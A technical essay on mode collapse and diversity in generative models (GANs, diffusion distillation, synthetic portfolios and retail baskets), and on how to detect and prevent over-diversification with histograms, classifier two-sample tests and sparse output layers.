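The theorem about generators with few outputs shows that a collapsed generator can pass a discriminator of limited size, but it doesn't show that training produces such a generator. Arora and Zhang (2017) looked for collapse in trained GANs in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* Nobody can look through hundreds of thousands of images for repeats, so they used the birthday paradox, which is that in a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday.

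If a generator has $N$ equally likely images, the probability that a batch of $s$ contains a duplicate is roughly

$$1 - e^{-s^2/(2N)}$$

This reaches 50% when $N$ is about $0.72\,s^2$. Arora and Zhang round the coefficient up to 1, giving $s^2$. For each batch, they had a program find the 20 most similar pairs and checked by eye whether any pair showed practically the same image.

They tested DCGAN, a standard image GAN, on photographs of celebrities. Batches of about 400 generated faces contained a duplicate at least half the time, so they put the number of distinct faces below 400², or 160,000. The formula gives about 115,000. With batches of 640, the probability of a duplicate rose to 90%, which corresponds to about 89,000 distinct faces. All three figures are smaller than the training set, which has over 200,000 photographs. Another GAN, ALI, needed batches of 1,000 to produce duplicates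 as often, which suggests up to a million distinct faces. The duplicated faces didn't closely match any training photograph, so the generators hadn't simply memorised a few examples.

These numbers measure repetition more than the number of distinct images. If one image makes up 10% of the output, a batch of 20 has a 61% chance of containing it at least twice, however varied the other 90% is. Arora and Zhang acknowledge this and argue that such an imbalance would also be a failure.

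They couldn't compare GANs with variational autoencoders, an older kind of generator trained without a discriminator, because the autoencoders' faces were too blurry to judge. The test therefore showed that GANs of 2017 lacked variety, but not that other methods had more. A GAN trained on bedrooms also had a different problem. The same pattern of noise appeared in 43 of 900 images, making them both repetitive and unrealistic.

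Arora and Zhang also found that diversity grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off, as the theorem would suggest. Lin, Khetan and colleagues later ran a similar test and got a much less regular result. As they increased the discriminator's size, the share of 1,024-face batches with a duplicate fell from 100% to 42%, rose to 86%, then fell to 65%.

### Showing the discriminator several outputs

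PacGAN's discriminator takes two or more examples together, either all real or all generated, and classifies the group as a whole. If the data are half 2s and half 8s, half of the real pairs contain one of each, while a collapsed generator produces only pairs of identical numbers. The discriminator can score a pair higher when its two numbers differ, so training can push the generator's outputs apart.

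Packing also changes which generators look worst. Suppose the real data are the ten digits in equal proportions. One generator never produces two of the digits but produces the other eight equally often. Another produces all ten, but five of them 14% of the time each and the other five 6% of the time each. For single digits, both generators are equally far from the real data, since the largest difference in probability over all sets of digits is 0.20 for each. For pairs of digits, the largest difference over all sets of pairs is 0.36 for the generator with missing digits and 0.24 for the one with uneven digits. Lin, Khetan and colleagues prove more generally that packing penalises generators with strong mode collapse.

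Their main experiment used images made of three handwritten digits stacked as colour channels, which gives 1,000 possible combinations. They counted how many combinations appeared among 26,000 generated images:

| Generator | One at a time | Packs of 2 | Packs of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | 79 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| DCGAN, discriminator a quarter of the generator's size | 79 | 485 | 667 |
| WGAN-GP, smaller networks | 314 | 928 | 966 |

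The first and last rows average 10 training runs, and the middle row averages 50. Packs of 4 increased the full-size discriminator's parameter count by only 0.3%, so extra capacity doesn't explain the improvement. The WGAN-GP row is relevant to the fund study, which used the same kind of critic. Using a Wasserstein distance doesn't by itself prevent collapse when a limited network estimates that distance.

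However, the results without packing depend heavily on the set-up. Lin, Khetan and colleagues cite earlier work in which an ordinary GAN with a large enough discriminator learned all 1,000 combinations.

### Penalties for missing data and for implausible outputs

Besides what the discriminator sees, the training objective matters. The KL divergence has two directions:

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = E_p\left[\log \frac{p}{q}\right], \qquad \text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = E_q\left[\log \frac{q}{p}\right]$$

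The forward direction, on the left, averages over real data and becomes very large when the generator almost never produces something common in the real data. The reverse direction averages over generated outputs and becomes very large when they fall where real data are rare. Objectives like the first are called mass-covering, and objectives like the second are called mode-seeking.

For example, suppose the real data form two narrow peaks at 2 and 8, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the generator can only produce a single bell curve. It could cover both peaks, along with the empty space between them, or settle on one:

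| Bell curve | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen-Shannon | Squared MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 5, standard deviation 3.04 | 1.1 | 5.8 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Mean 2, standard deviation 0.5 | 35.3 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.41 |

The wide curve has a lower forward KL, but the narrow curve has a lower reverse KL and a lower Jensen-Shannon divergence, the basis of the original GAN's objective.

The forward direction is closely related to moment matching. *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) notes that minimising the forward direction is the same as maximum likelihood. Fitting a bell curve by maximum likelihood means matching the mean and variance of the data, so in this example moment matching does spread the model across the data.

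It doesn't always. The MMD column, computed with the kernel $e^{-(x-y)^2/2}$, also favours the wide curve, but Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (*A note on the evaluation of generative models*, 2015) got the opposite result with another mixture of peaks. They fitted a bell curve with the same width in every direction. Minimising forward KL gave a wide curve that covered a lot of empty space, while minimising either MMD or the Jensen-Shannon divergence gave a curve on one peak. So matching moments with a kernel can give as narrow a fit as minimising the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the one associated with GANs. Theis and colleagues also warn that what a GAN optimises in practice can be very different from that divergence.

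Nor does adversarial training have to use a mode-seeking objective. Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016), in *f-GAN*, show how to train a critic $T$ for a whole family of divergences, including forward KL. In that case the critic maximises

$$E_p[T(x)] - E_q\left[e^{T(x)-1}\right]$$

*f-GAN: Training Generative Neural Samplers using Variational Divergence Minimization* shows that adversarial training can minimize forward KL. The critic $T$ maximizes $\mathbb{E}_p[T] - \mathbb{E}_q[e^{T-1}]$, where $p$ is the data distribution and $q$ is the model's. The best critic is $T = 1 + \log(p/q)$, which makes the second term 1 and the whole objective exactly $\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$. The paper also fits a single Gaussian to a mixture of Gaussians. The best fit had a standard deviation of 1.83 for forward KL, 1.75 for Jensen-Shannon and 1.63 for reverse KL, and the means learned with a critic came within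 0.03 of the best ones. In this small test, the spread depended on the divergence, even though the training was adversarial each time.

If the generator could produce two peaks, all of these objectives would have the same best solution. The differences between them matter because real generators and discriminators are imperfect.

A generator can also get stuck. The narrow curve has a reverse KL of log 2, or 0.69, and moving it slightly doesn't help, because reverse KL averages over the generator's own outputs, which are all near 2. *Data-Forcing Distillation* (2026) describes this problem in distribution matching distillation (DMD), which trains a fast student generator to imitate a slow teacher. DMD minimises reverse KL, so a student that has dropped a mode gets no gradient to recover it. A later version, DMD2, partly compensates for this with an adversarial term meant to add variety, using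 a discriminator trained on real images.

### Are generated images less varied than real ones?

In newer measurements, both GANs and other generators lack variety. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov, 2026) compares real images with samples from well-known generators, mostly from 2018 to 2023, using two scores that roughly count how many different kinds of image a collection contains.

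Both scores are computed from the similarity $k$ between every pair of images, measured with features from the DINOv2 network. The RKE score is one divided by the average of $k^2$. If a collection consists of groups of identical images with no similarity between groups, RKE equals one divided by the sum of the groups' squared shares. A portfolio's effective number of holdings has the same formula, but here it is applied to a collection of outputs instead of the weights within a single output. The Vendi score uses entropy instead of squares, so it gives more weight to rare kinds of image. For ten equally common such groups, both scores are 10.

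| ImageNet | Type | Vendi | RKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images | | 2,534 | 36.8 |
| ADM | Diffusion | 2,280 | 29.7 |
| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 2,210 | 31.3 |
| GigaGAN | GAN | 2,174 | 30.6 |
| LDM | Diffusion | 2,155 | 34.1 |
| BigGAN | GAN | 1,655 | 26.9 |

Every generator scored below the real images. BigGAN, the oldest, was far behind, but the two newer GANs produced images about as varied as those from the diffusion models. For photographs of faces, the real images had a Vendi score of 513, compared with 344 for StyleGAN-XL and 295 for LDM. A variational autoencoder, whose training approximates the mass-covering objective, scored lowest, at 153. For bedrooms, the diffusion models scored higher (225 to 239) than the GANs (197 to 204). Neither score measures realism, so strange outputs could raise both.

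Farnia and colleagues suggest that part of the shortfall in diversity comes from the training data. A thousand draws from a distribution with 16,384 equally likely values can contain at most 1,000 of them, so a finite sample tends to be less varied than its source. They prove that the expected logarithm of the Vendi score never falls as the sample grows. A generator that matches its training set would therefore also have too little variety.

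They also trained StyleGAN-XL on less data. Its Vendi score was 2,203 with the full ImageNet dataset, 1,432 with half of it and 255 with a tenth. For LDM on faces, the score fell from 295 with the full dataset to 261 with half and 170 with a quarter.

This shows that the amount of training data matters, but the finite-sample argument explains little of the fall. A tenth of ImageNet is about 100,000 images, and the researchers computed Vendi scores on at most 20,000. If you drew 20,000 times at random from those 100,000 images, you would get about 18,000 different ones. A generator that only reproduced its small training set should therefore score nearly as high as the real data, rather than 255. Farnia and colleagues themselves note that even overfitted models didn't reproduce enough of their training images to recover the diversity. Most of the loss must come from how the generator trains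 on limited data.

### Fewer implausible images without guidance

In *Adversarial Flow Models*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that adversarial training has a corresponding advantage over flow matching, a relative of diffusion that learns to turn noise into images in many small steps. Flow matching learns each step by minimising a squared error, which treats all differences of the same size alike, whether or not they make an image look wrong. It is also connected to forward KL, so it tends to cover all the data. They suggest this is why flow-matching models often produce implausible images without guidance towards typical examples of a class. A discriminator can learn which differences matter, and its objective is closer to the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

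Their own model trains against a discriminator, with a penalty for moving each output far from its seed. The penalty gives the generator a preferred way to pair seeds with images. Without the penalty, training diverged.

| ImageNet, no guidance | Network evaluations | FID | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL/2 (diffusion) | 250 | 9.62 | 0.67 |
| SiT-XL/2 (flow matching) | 250 | 8.30 | |
| Adversarial flow, XL/2 | 1 | 3.98 | 0.78 |
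| Adversarial flow, XL/2 | 2 | 2.36 | 0.81 |

These models all use the same compressed image format and nearly the same architecture. The adversarial models' higher precision supports the argument, since it means they produced fewer implausible images. But some of the adversarial versions had a recall of 0.53 to 0.54, compared with 0.67 for DiT-XL/2, which means they covered less of the real variety.

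But a better representation can improve precision without a discriminator, and with a smaller loss of coverage. RAE-XL, a diffusion model that works in DINOv2's feature space, had a precision of 0.80, a recall of 0.63 and an FID of 1.87, also without guidance. Lin, Yang and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis, and no experiment separates the effect of the squared error from that of the representation.

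### One teacher, three training losses

*Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence about the adversarial loss itself, because it compares students that differ only in their loss. All were trained from the same text-to-image model, FLUX.1-dev, with the same four-step architecture and data. ADD used an adversarial loss, DMD2 combined distribution matching with an adversarial loss, and MeanFlow used neither and learned the teacher's path by regression.

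In one experiment, researchers generated many images for each prompt and scored the best of the first $k$. This reveals a lack of variety that scoring one image per prompt would miss. For example, a model that always succeeds on half of the prompts and never on the others has a 50% success rate, however many attempts it gets. A model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt, whatever the prompt, has a 20% success rate with one attempt but about 89% with ten.

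The ADD student beat its teacher with up to 16 images per prompt but fell behind at 32 and 64. Its images for a given prompt were much more alike than the teacher's. DMD2 lost variety as training continued, while MeanFlow kept its variety and stayed ahead of the teacher throughout. Stronger guidance made DMD2's decline worse, but it occurred even at the lowest guidance setting.

This is good evidence that adversarial training can narrow a generator's output compared with regression. Wang and colleagues didn't train a student by moment matching, so their experiment doesn't show whether adversarial training or moment matching narrows the output more.

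Other work on distillation attributes more of the collapse in diversity to guidance. *1.x-Distill* (2026) identifies strong teacher guidance as an important cause. *Efficient Hybrid Distillation* (2026) argues that the effect compounds, because the teacher applies guidance to student images that guidance has already shifted, and that an adversarial loss can counteract it. The step at which diversity is lost also matters. In *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026), Tang, Wang and colleagues restored most of the diversity by replacing only the first of a student's four steps with the teacher's.

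### Spread within one output and variety across outputs

The evidence doesn't support a general rule that adversarial training produces less varied samples than moment matching. Adversarial training is often accompanied by reduced variety, but a packed discriminator or a different divergence can change that. Matching fixed statistics can also reduce variety, although training with FD-loss brought the variety of generated images close to that of real images while keeping precision at least as high.

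The rule also mixes up spread within one portfolio with variety across many. A generator can be over-diversified and collapsed at the same time. If $\bar{w}$ is the average of all the portfolios a generator produces, then

$$E\left[\|w\|^2\right] = \|\bar{w}\|^2 + E\left[\|w - \bar{w}\|^2\right]$$

The left side is the average Herfindahl index, and the last term measures how much the portfolios differ from one another. In the made-up market, the average of many randomly chosen 40-stock portfolios is again close to the tilted one:

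| Generator | Average Herfindahl index | Index of the average portfolio | Variety across portfolios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real managers | 0.025 | 0.0025 | 0.0225 |
| Always the tilted portfolio | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0 |
| Always the same 40 stocks | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0 |

The over-diversified generator already lacks variety because it always produces the average portfolio. A critic that corrects the concentration can result in varied portfolios (first row) or in the same concentrated portfolio every time (last row). The number of holdings and the Herfindahl index can't distinguish these results.

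In the fund study, each generated portfolio has a real counterpart, so giving every fund the same portfolio would cause large errors. But the count, concentration and turnover errors don't compare generated portfolios with one another, so they can't show whether generated portfolios for funds with similar strategies share stocks more often than the real ones do.

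## How can over-diversification be detected and prevented?

The average number of items can be right even if most outputs have the wrong number. Suppose every basket in a shop contains milk. Half of the baskets also contain both pasta and sauce, and the other half contain neither. A generator puts pasta in half of its baskets and sauce in half, but chooses them independently. Its baskets hold two items on average, as real ones do, and every product appears as often as it should. But half of the generated baskets hold exactly two items, while every real basket holds either one or three.

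### Counting the items in each output

A histogram of basket sizes would show the problem immediately, because the real baskets have one item or three and the generator makes too few of both.

*RetailSynth* (Xia, Arian and colleagues, 2023) reports the same pattern in a simulator of grocery shoppers. The simulated customers decide whether to visit the store, which categories to buy from, which product to choose in each category and how many units to take. The researchers calibrated these decisions on The Complete Journey, a public dataset of one year's purchases by more than 2,000 households. On a scale where 1 means identical distributions, the fit was above 0.82 for all four decisions. But the simulator produced too few baskets with one or two categories and too few with 35 or more.

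They attribute this to the assumption that customers choose each category independently. If a customer buys from 10 categories on average, the number of categories has a standard deviation of at most √10, or about 3.2, when the choices are independent. When buying pasta makes buying sauce more likely, the number varies more.

Neural generators have similar trouble. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Retail Data Science*, trained two GANs and three diffusion models on the same dataset. Most real baskets are small and a few are very large. Only two of the five generators reproduced this distribution, and one of those made too many large baskets.

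*SynthCorp* (2026), a platform that generates artificial company records, has the retail equivalent of over-diversification. In its real reference data, 90% of baskets have a single line on the receipt, and the average is 1.14 lines. In the three generated retail datasets, only 26% to 37% of baskets have a single line, and the averages are 2.0 to 2.6. The program multiplies the number of people in a party by the number of items per person, which makes single-line baskets less common.

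A good match can also be misleading. In *Generating Realistic Sequences of Customer-level Transactions for Retail Datasets*, Doan, Veira and colleagues (2019) trained a GAN whose baskets held 3.85 products on average, compared with 4.08 in the real data. But the program drew each basket's size from the baskets of similar real customers, and the generator only filled the basket, one product at a time.

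For portfolios, it helps to plot the Herfindahl index as well, because tiny holdings can distort the count. Moving money from one large holding to another changes the index but not the count.

### Statistics that training didn't use

Matching the distribution of basket sizes exactly doesn't show that a generator puts the right products together. Xia, Wang and colleagues measured this with lift, which is how many times more likely a shopper is to buy one product if the basket already contains another. For frequently bought pairs, lift was 1.73 in the training data and 1.72 in real data held out from training. Two of the five generators had lifts of 4.83 and 20.89, and the other three produced no frequent pairs.

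A lift of 4.83 is hard to judge by itself, so the second real sample serves as a baseline. Two real samples differ by only 0.01.

Doan and colleagues looked at sequences of purchases, such as skin treatment in one week and perfume in a later one. The generated data contained 98 of the 100 most common real sequences of product categories. However, all twelve of the more detailed sequences listed in the paper are 2 to 3.5 times as common in the generated data as in the real data. One likely reason is that the program generates five baskets per customer, one for each week, while the real data have about 2.6 per customer over the same period (174,301 baskets from 66,000 customers). A histogram of baskets per customer would have shown this difference.

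A statistic stops being held out once researchers use it to choose between training runs. If they train 20 generators and keep the one with the smallest count error, that error will look better than it should.

### Training a new classifier

Nobody can list every statistic that might be wrong, but a classifier can search for differences. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the procedure:

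1. Collect equal numbers of real and generated examples, and label them.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set to predict the labels.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
5. Work out how likely an accuracy this high would be if the classifier were guessing.

If the two distributions are the same, the classifier's expected accuracy is 50%, with a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$ for $n$ test examples. With 1,000 test examples, an accuracy above 52.6% is significant at the 5% level. According to the formula for the test's power, if the classifier's true accuracy is 55%, the test detects a difference about 94% of the time with 1,000 test examples, but only 26% of the time with 100.

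The classifier has to be new, because the generator has already trained against its own discriminator. It can also use more information than the discriminator. In Doan and colleagues' GAN, the discriminator received one product at a time, so it could not detect odd combinations, but their test classifier received whole baskets. Its accuracy was 63.4% when the input listed the categories in each basket, 66.3% with subcategories, and 70.4% with an average of numerical descriptions of the individual products.

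They take the result for categories as a sign that the baskets are plausible. But an accuracy of 63.4% means that some identifiable group of baskets is about 27 percentage points more common in one dataset than in the other. The real difference could be much larger, because they used logistic regression, which gives each category a number and adds up the numbers for the categories in a basket. If every category is equally common in both datasets, logistic regression can do no better than guessing. It would score 50% on the baskets with milk, pasta and sauce, while a classifier that checks whether pasta and sauce appear together would score 75%.

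Logistic regression only tests whether the averages of its inputs match. Like the linear critic described earlier, it would miss the tilted whole-market portfolio in the made-up market. A decision tree or a small neural network would find the difference easily.

A classifier accuracy of 50% doesn't prove that the distributions match. Rafi, Rosa and colleagues (2026) give two reasons in *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images*. Another classifier might still tell the real examples from the generated ones, and a generator that copies real examples with tiny changes would also pass the test. To address the first problem, they train several kinds of classifier and check that these can detect known defects. Their classifiers separated handwritten digits from very slightly blurred copies with over 90% accuracy. A similar check for portfolios could add a few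 dozen tiny holdings to real portfolios and test whether the classifier can tell the altered portfolios from the originals.

We can check for copying by measuring the distance from each generated example to the nearest training example, and comparing it with the same distance for unseen real examples. Xia, Wang and colleagues found average distances of 4.0 to 10.9 for their generators and 1.0 for unseen real records. These distances make copying unlikely, but they also suggest that many generated records are unlike any real ones.

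A classifier can reach high accuracy for a trivial reason: real portfolios contain exact zeros and a softmax never outputs one, so it could score 100% just by looking for zeros. Rounding weights below 0.01% to zero in both groups and training another classifier would show whether the two groups differ in other ways. Rafi and colleagues ran a similar test on images by gradually removing detail. For real and generated faces of 256 × 256 pixels, accuracy fell to about 50% only once they had shrunk the images to 4 × 4, so the differences went far beyond fine pixel noise.

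The test remains common for synthetic tables, where *Flow Matching for Tabular Data Synthesis* (2025) uses it as a detection score. In *Seeing Like a Shopper*, by Kim, Baek and Lee (2026), AI models that can process images shopped for simulated households. The paper reported how well a classifier separated these trips from real ones and, as a useful baseline, how well it separated two real trips.

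### What a concentration target misses

If generated portfolios are too spread out, the obvious remedy is to add a concentration target. In the made-up market, a Herfindahl target of 0.025 excludes the tilted portfolio, whose index is only 0.0025.

But the lopsided portfolio from earlier, with 15.35% in one stock and about 0.17% in each of the others, also meets this target. If the large holding has an $x$ of about 0.5, the portfolio's exposure is only 0.08, so it still misses the exposure target. To fix this, put 15.02% of the money in that stock and the remaining 84.98% in the tilted whole-market portfolio. Both parts have an exposure of 0.5, so the mixture does too. If the share in the single stock is $t$, the mixture's index is

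$$t^2 + 0.0025\,(1 - t^2)$$

which equals 0.025 when $t$ is 0.1502. The stock's total weight is 15.23%, because the tilted portfolio holds a little of it as well. The other holdings range from 0.02% to 0.32%.

| Portfolio | Exposure | Herfindahl index | Largest weight | Holdings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real fund | 0.5 | 0.025 | 2.5% | 40 |
| Tilted whole market | 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.37% | 500 |
| One large holding, the rest equal | 0.08 | 0.025 | 15.35% | 500 |
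| One large holding, the rest tilted | 0.5 | 0.025 | 15.23% | 500 |

The last portfolio has zero loss on both targets and still holds every stock.

A third target, for the number of holdings, excludes it. In this example, the targets for count and concentration together determine the size of each holding, because 40 stocks can have an index of 0.025 only if their weights are equal. They wouldn't determine the sizes in a fund with unequal holdings. The targets still leave the choice of stocks open, since more than 10⁵⁰ sets of 40 stocks have an average $x$ within 0.01 of 0.5. The generator could use the same set for every fund, or replace all 40 stocks every month.

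The number of holdings is also an awkward training target. Cutting a holding from 0.17% to 0.16% doesn't change the count, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Jo and Cho (2024), in *DCC*, replace the count with a smooth version in which a stock with weight $w$ contributes

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(w - \epsilon)}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the cutoff. This is close to 0 below the cutoff and close to 1 above it, provided that $a$ is large. With 500 stocks and a cutoff of 0.01%, $a$ has to exceed about 62,000, or the errors for empty positions could add up to a whole stock. At that value, the gradient for a holding of 0.17% is below 10⁻³⁵, so a generator that holds the whole market would learn nothing from it. Starting with a smaller $a$ and raising it during training might help. Jo and Cho used their method to track a stock index with a limited number of stocks, and didn't train a neural generator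 with it.

### Building sparsity into the output

Another option is to change the generator's last layer. Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, propose a replacement for softmax that can output exact zeros. It subtracts the same number $\tau$ from every score and sets negative results to zero:

$$w_i = \max(0,\; s_i - \tau)$$

The sparsemax layer sets $\tau$ so that the weights sum to 1. For scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0, $\tau$ is 0.15 and the weights are 0.65, 0.35 and 0. Softmax would put about 21% in the last item. To hold only 40 stocks, in equal amounts, sparsemax needs a gap of 0.025 between their scores and the rest, whereas softmax needs a gap of about 5.5 to keep each other stock's weight below 0.01%. *Multi-objective Portfolio Optimization Via Gradient Descent* (2025) recommends sparsemax for choosing among hundreds of assets because it avoids spreading the money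 thinly.

Sparsemax allows zero weights but doesn't require them. If the scores are the weights of the tilted whole-market portfolio, the layer returns them unchanged and the exposure loss is zero. Sparsemax also gives no gradient to stocks whose weight is zero, so training may have trouble bringing them back.

A stricter way to prevent over-diversification is to set a hard limit on the number of holdings. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-focused Sparse Tangent Portfolio Optimization*, build portfolios with a fixed number of stocks, $k$. Finding the best $k$ stocks exactly is NP-hard, so they use a smooth approximation that converts each stock's score to a value between 0 and 1, with the values summing to $k$. When the scores are far apart, about $k$ stocks get values near 1 and the rest get values near 0. But if $k$ is 40 and all 500 scores are equal, every stock gets 0.08,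 so the approximation doesn't narrow the selection.

The designer must also choose $k$ in advance. A fixed $k$ suits an investor who wants 40 stocks, but not a generator that must imitate both a fund with 30 stocks and an index fund with 500. Drawing $k$ from similar real examples, as Doan and colleagues did with basket sizes, would give a realistic range.

A generator can also learn when to stop adding nonzero entries. Ostheimer, Nagda and colleagues (2026), in *Skipping the Zeros in Diffusion Models for Sparse Data Generation*, studied data that are mostly zeros, such as images from particle detectors and measurements of gene activity in single cells. Ordinary diffusion models produced too few zeros. Their own model lists only the position and value of each nonzero entry until it outputs a stop signal. The number of zeros per example then closely matched the real data, without a critic.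 For a portfolio, the list would contain stocks and their weights. The model should list positions in ascending order, but in about 12% of the examples it generated for one particle dataset, the positions were out of order.

Ostheimer and colleagues also tried the simpler fix of setting small values to zero so that the average share of zeros was right. For example, on one set of detector images, this cut the error in the distribution of total transverse momentum from 220 to 24, compared with 16 for their own model. But the right number of nonzero values doesn't guarantee a realistic combination of them. The resulting images had isolated single pixels of energy, while real deposits form clusters.

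### Using whole real examples

Starting from a real example gives a realistic number and combination of items. The factor-tilt baseline in the fund study did this and came closer to the right number of holdings than the generator without a critic.

Kim and colleagues found that the AI shoppers also did little better than replaying an earlier trip by the same household. They measured how often each category in a simulated basket appeared in the household's later real trips. The average was 29.1% for the AI shoppers and 28.8% for replayed trips. A simple program that filled baskets according to the household's past purchase rates did slightly better than both, at 30.7%.

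These trips don't test basket size, because the AI shoppers received the number of items as an input. When they chose the number themselves, the results were mixed. In Taiwan, real customers who lived far from the store bought 1.33 times as many items per trip as those who lived nearby, and the ratio for the AI shoppers was 1.30. Across 12 groups of Russian customers, however, the AI shoppers' trip sizes had a correlation of only 0.20 with the real ones, compared with 0.77 for an age pattern taken from US data.

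Starting from a real example requires one for every output, so this method doesn't work for a new fund or customer. It may also produce near-copies of the real examples.

A fixed kernel distance on the full weights needs no starting example and no second network, but the choice of kernel matters. In the made-up market, a kernel based on squared distance can easily detect the tilted portfolio, as the earlier example showed. Portfolios with one large holding would be much harder to detect. If the large holding varies among stocks with an $x$ near 0.5, the average squared distance is about 0.045 whether we compare two such portfolios, two real funds or one of each, so the kernel distance computed from a limited batch would show little difference between these portfolios and real funds.

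Sorting each portfolio's weights from largest to smallest before comparing them would solve this. All the real funds then look identical, and a portfolio with one large holding is at a squared distance of about 0.036 from them. Sorting discards which stock each weight belongs to, so the loss would also need the original comparison. This example shows why Lopez-Paz and Oquab consider the need to choose a representation in advance a drawback of kernel tests.

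Kernel distances can also rank models differently from other measures. On one of Ostheimer and colleagues' gene datasets, a diffusion model with small values set to zero had an MMD of 0.34 and a rank correlation of 0.55 with the real data. Another kind of diffusion model had a much worse MMD (5.82) but a better correlation (0.87).

### When is a critic worth its cost?

A few explicit constraints are enough when the designer knows which properties matter and can measure them. For example, a market simulation might depend only on factor exposures, turnover, and the number and sizes of holdings. Then it makes sense to build the hard limits into the output layer, add targets for the other properties, and train a new classifier to tell whole generated portfolios from real ones. If its accuracy is close to that of a classifier trained to tell two samples of real portfolios apart, adding a critic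 would correct little.

If the accuracy is still high, the classifier may help explain why. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest examining which features it relies on and which examples it classifies most confidently. One could also train the classifier on the sorted weights alone. If it succeeds, the sizes of the holdings are wrong. If it succeeds only with the full portfolios, the generator probably picks the wrong stocks. If the problem is simple to describe, the designer can turn it into another target.

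There is more reason to use a critic when this process keeps finding new problems, or when the classifier succeeds but nobody can identify what it has found. Unrealistic combinations are a good example, because 500 stocks form 124,750 pairs, too many to set targets for by hand. The critic needs complete outputs, enough real examples and several updates for each generator update (Scholl and colleagues used three, and Doan and colleagues used five). It may still leave simple errors uncorrected, as it did with turnover in the fund study, so explicit targets for known properties remain useful.
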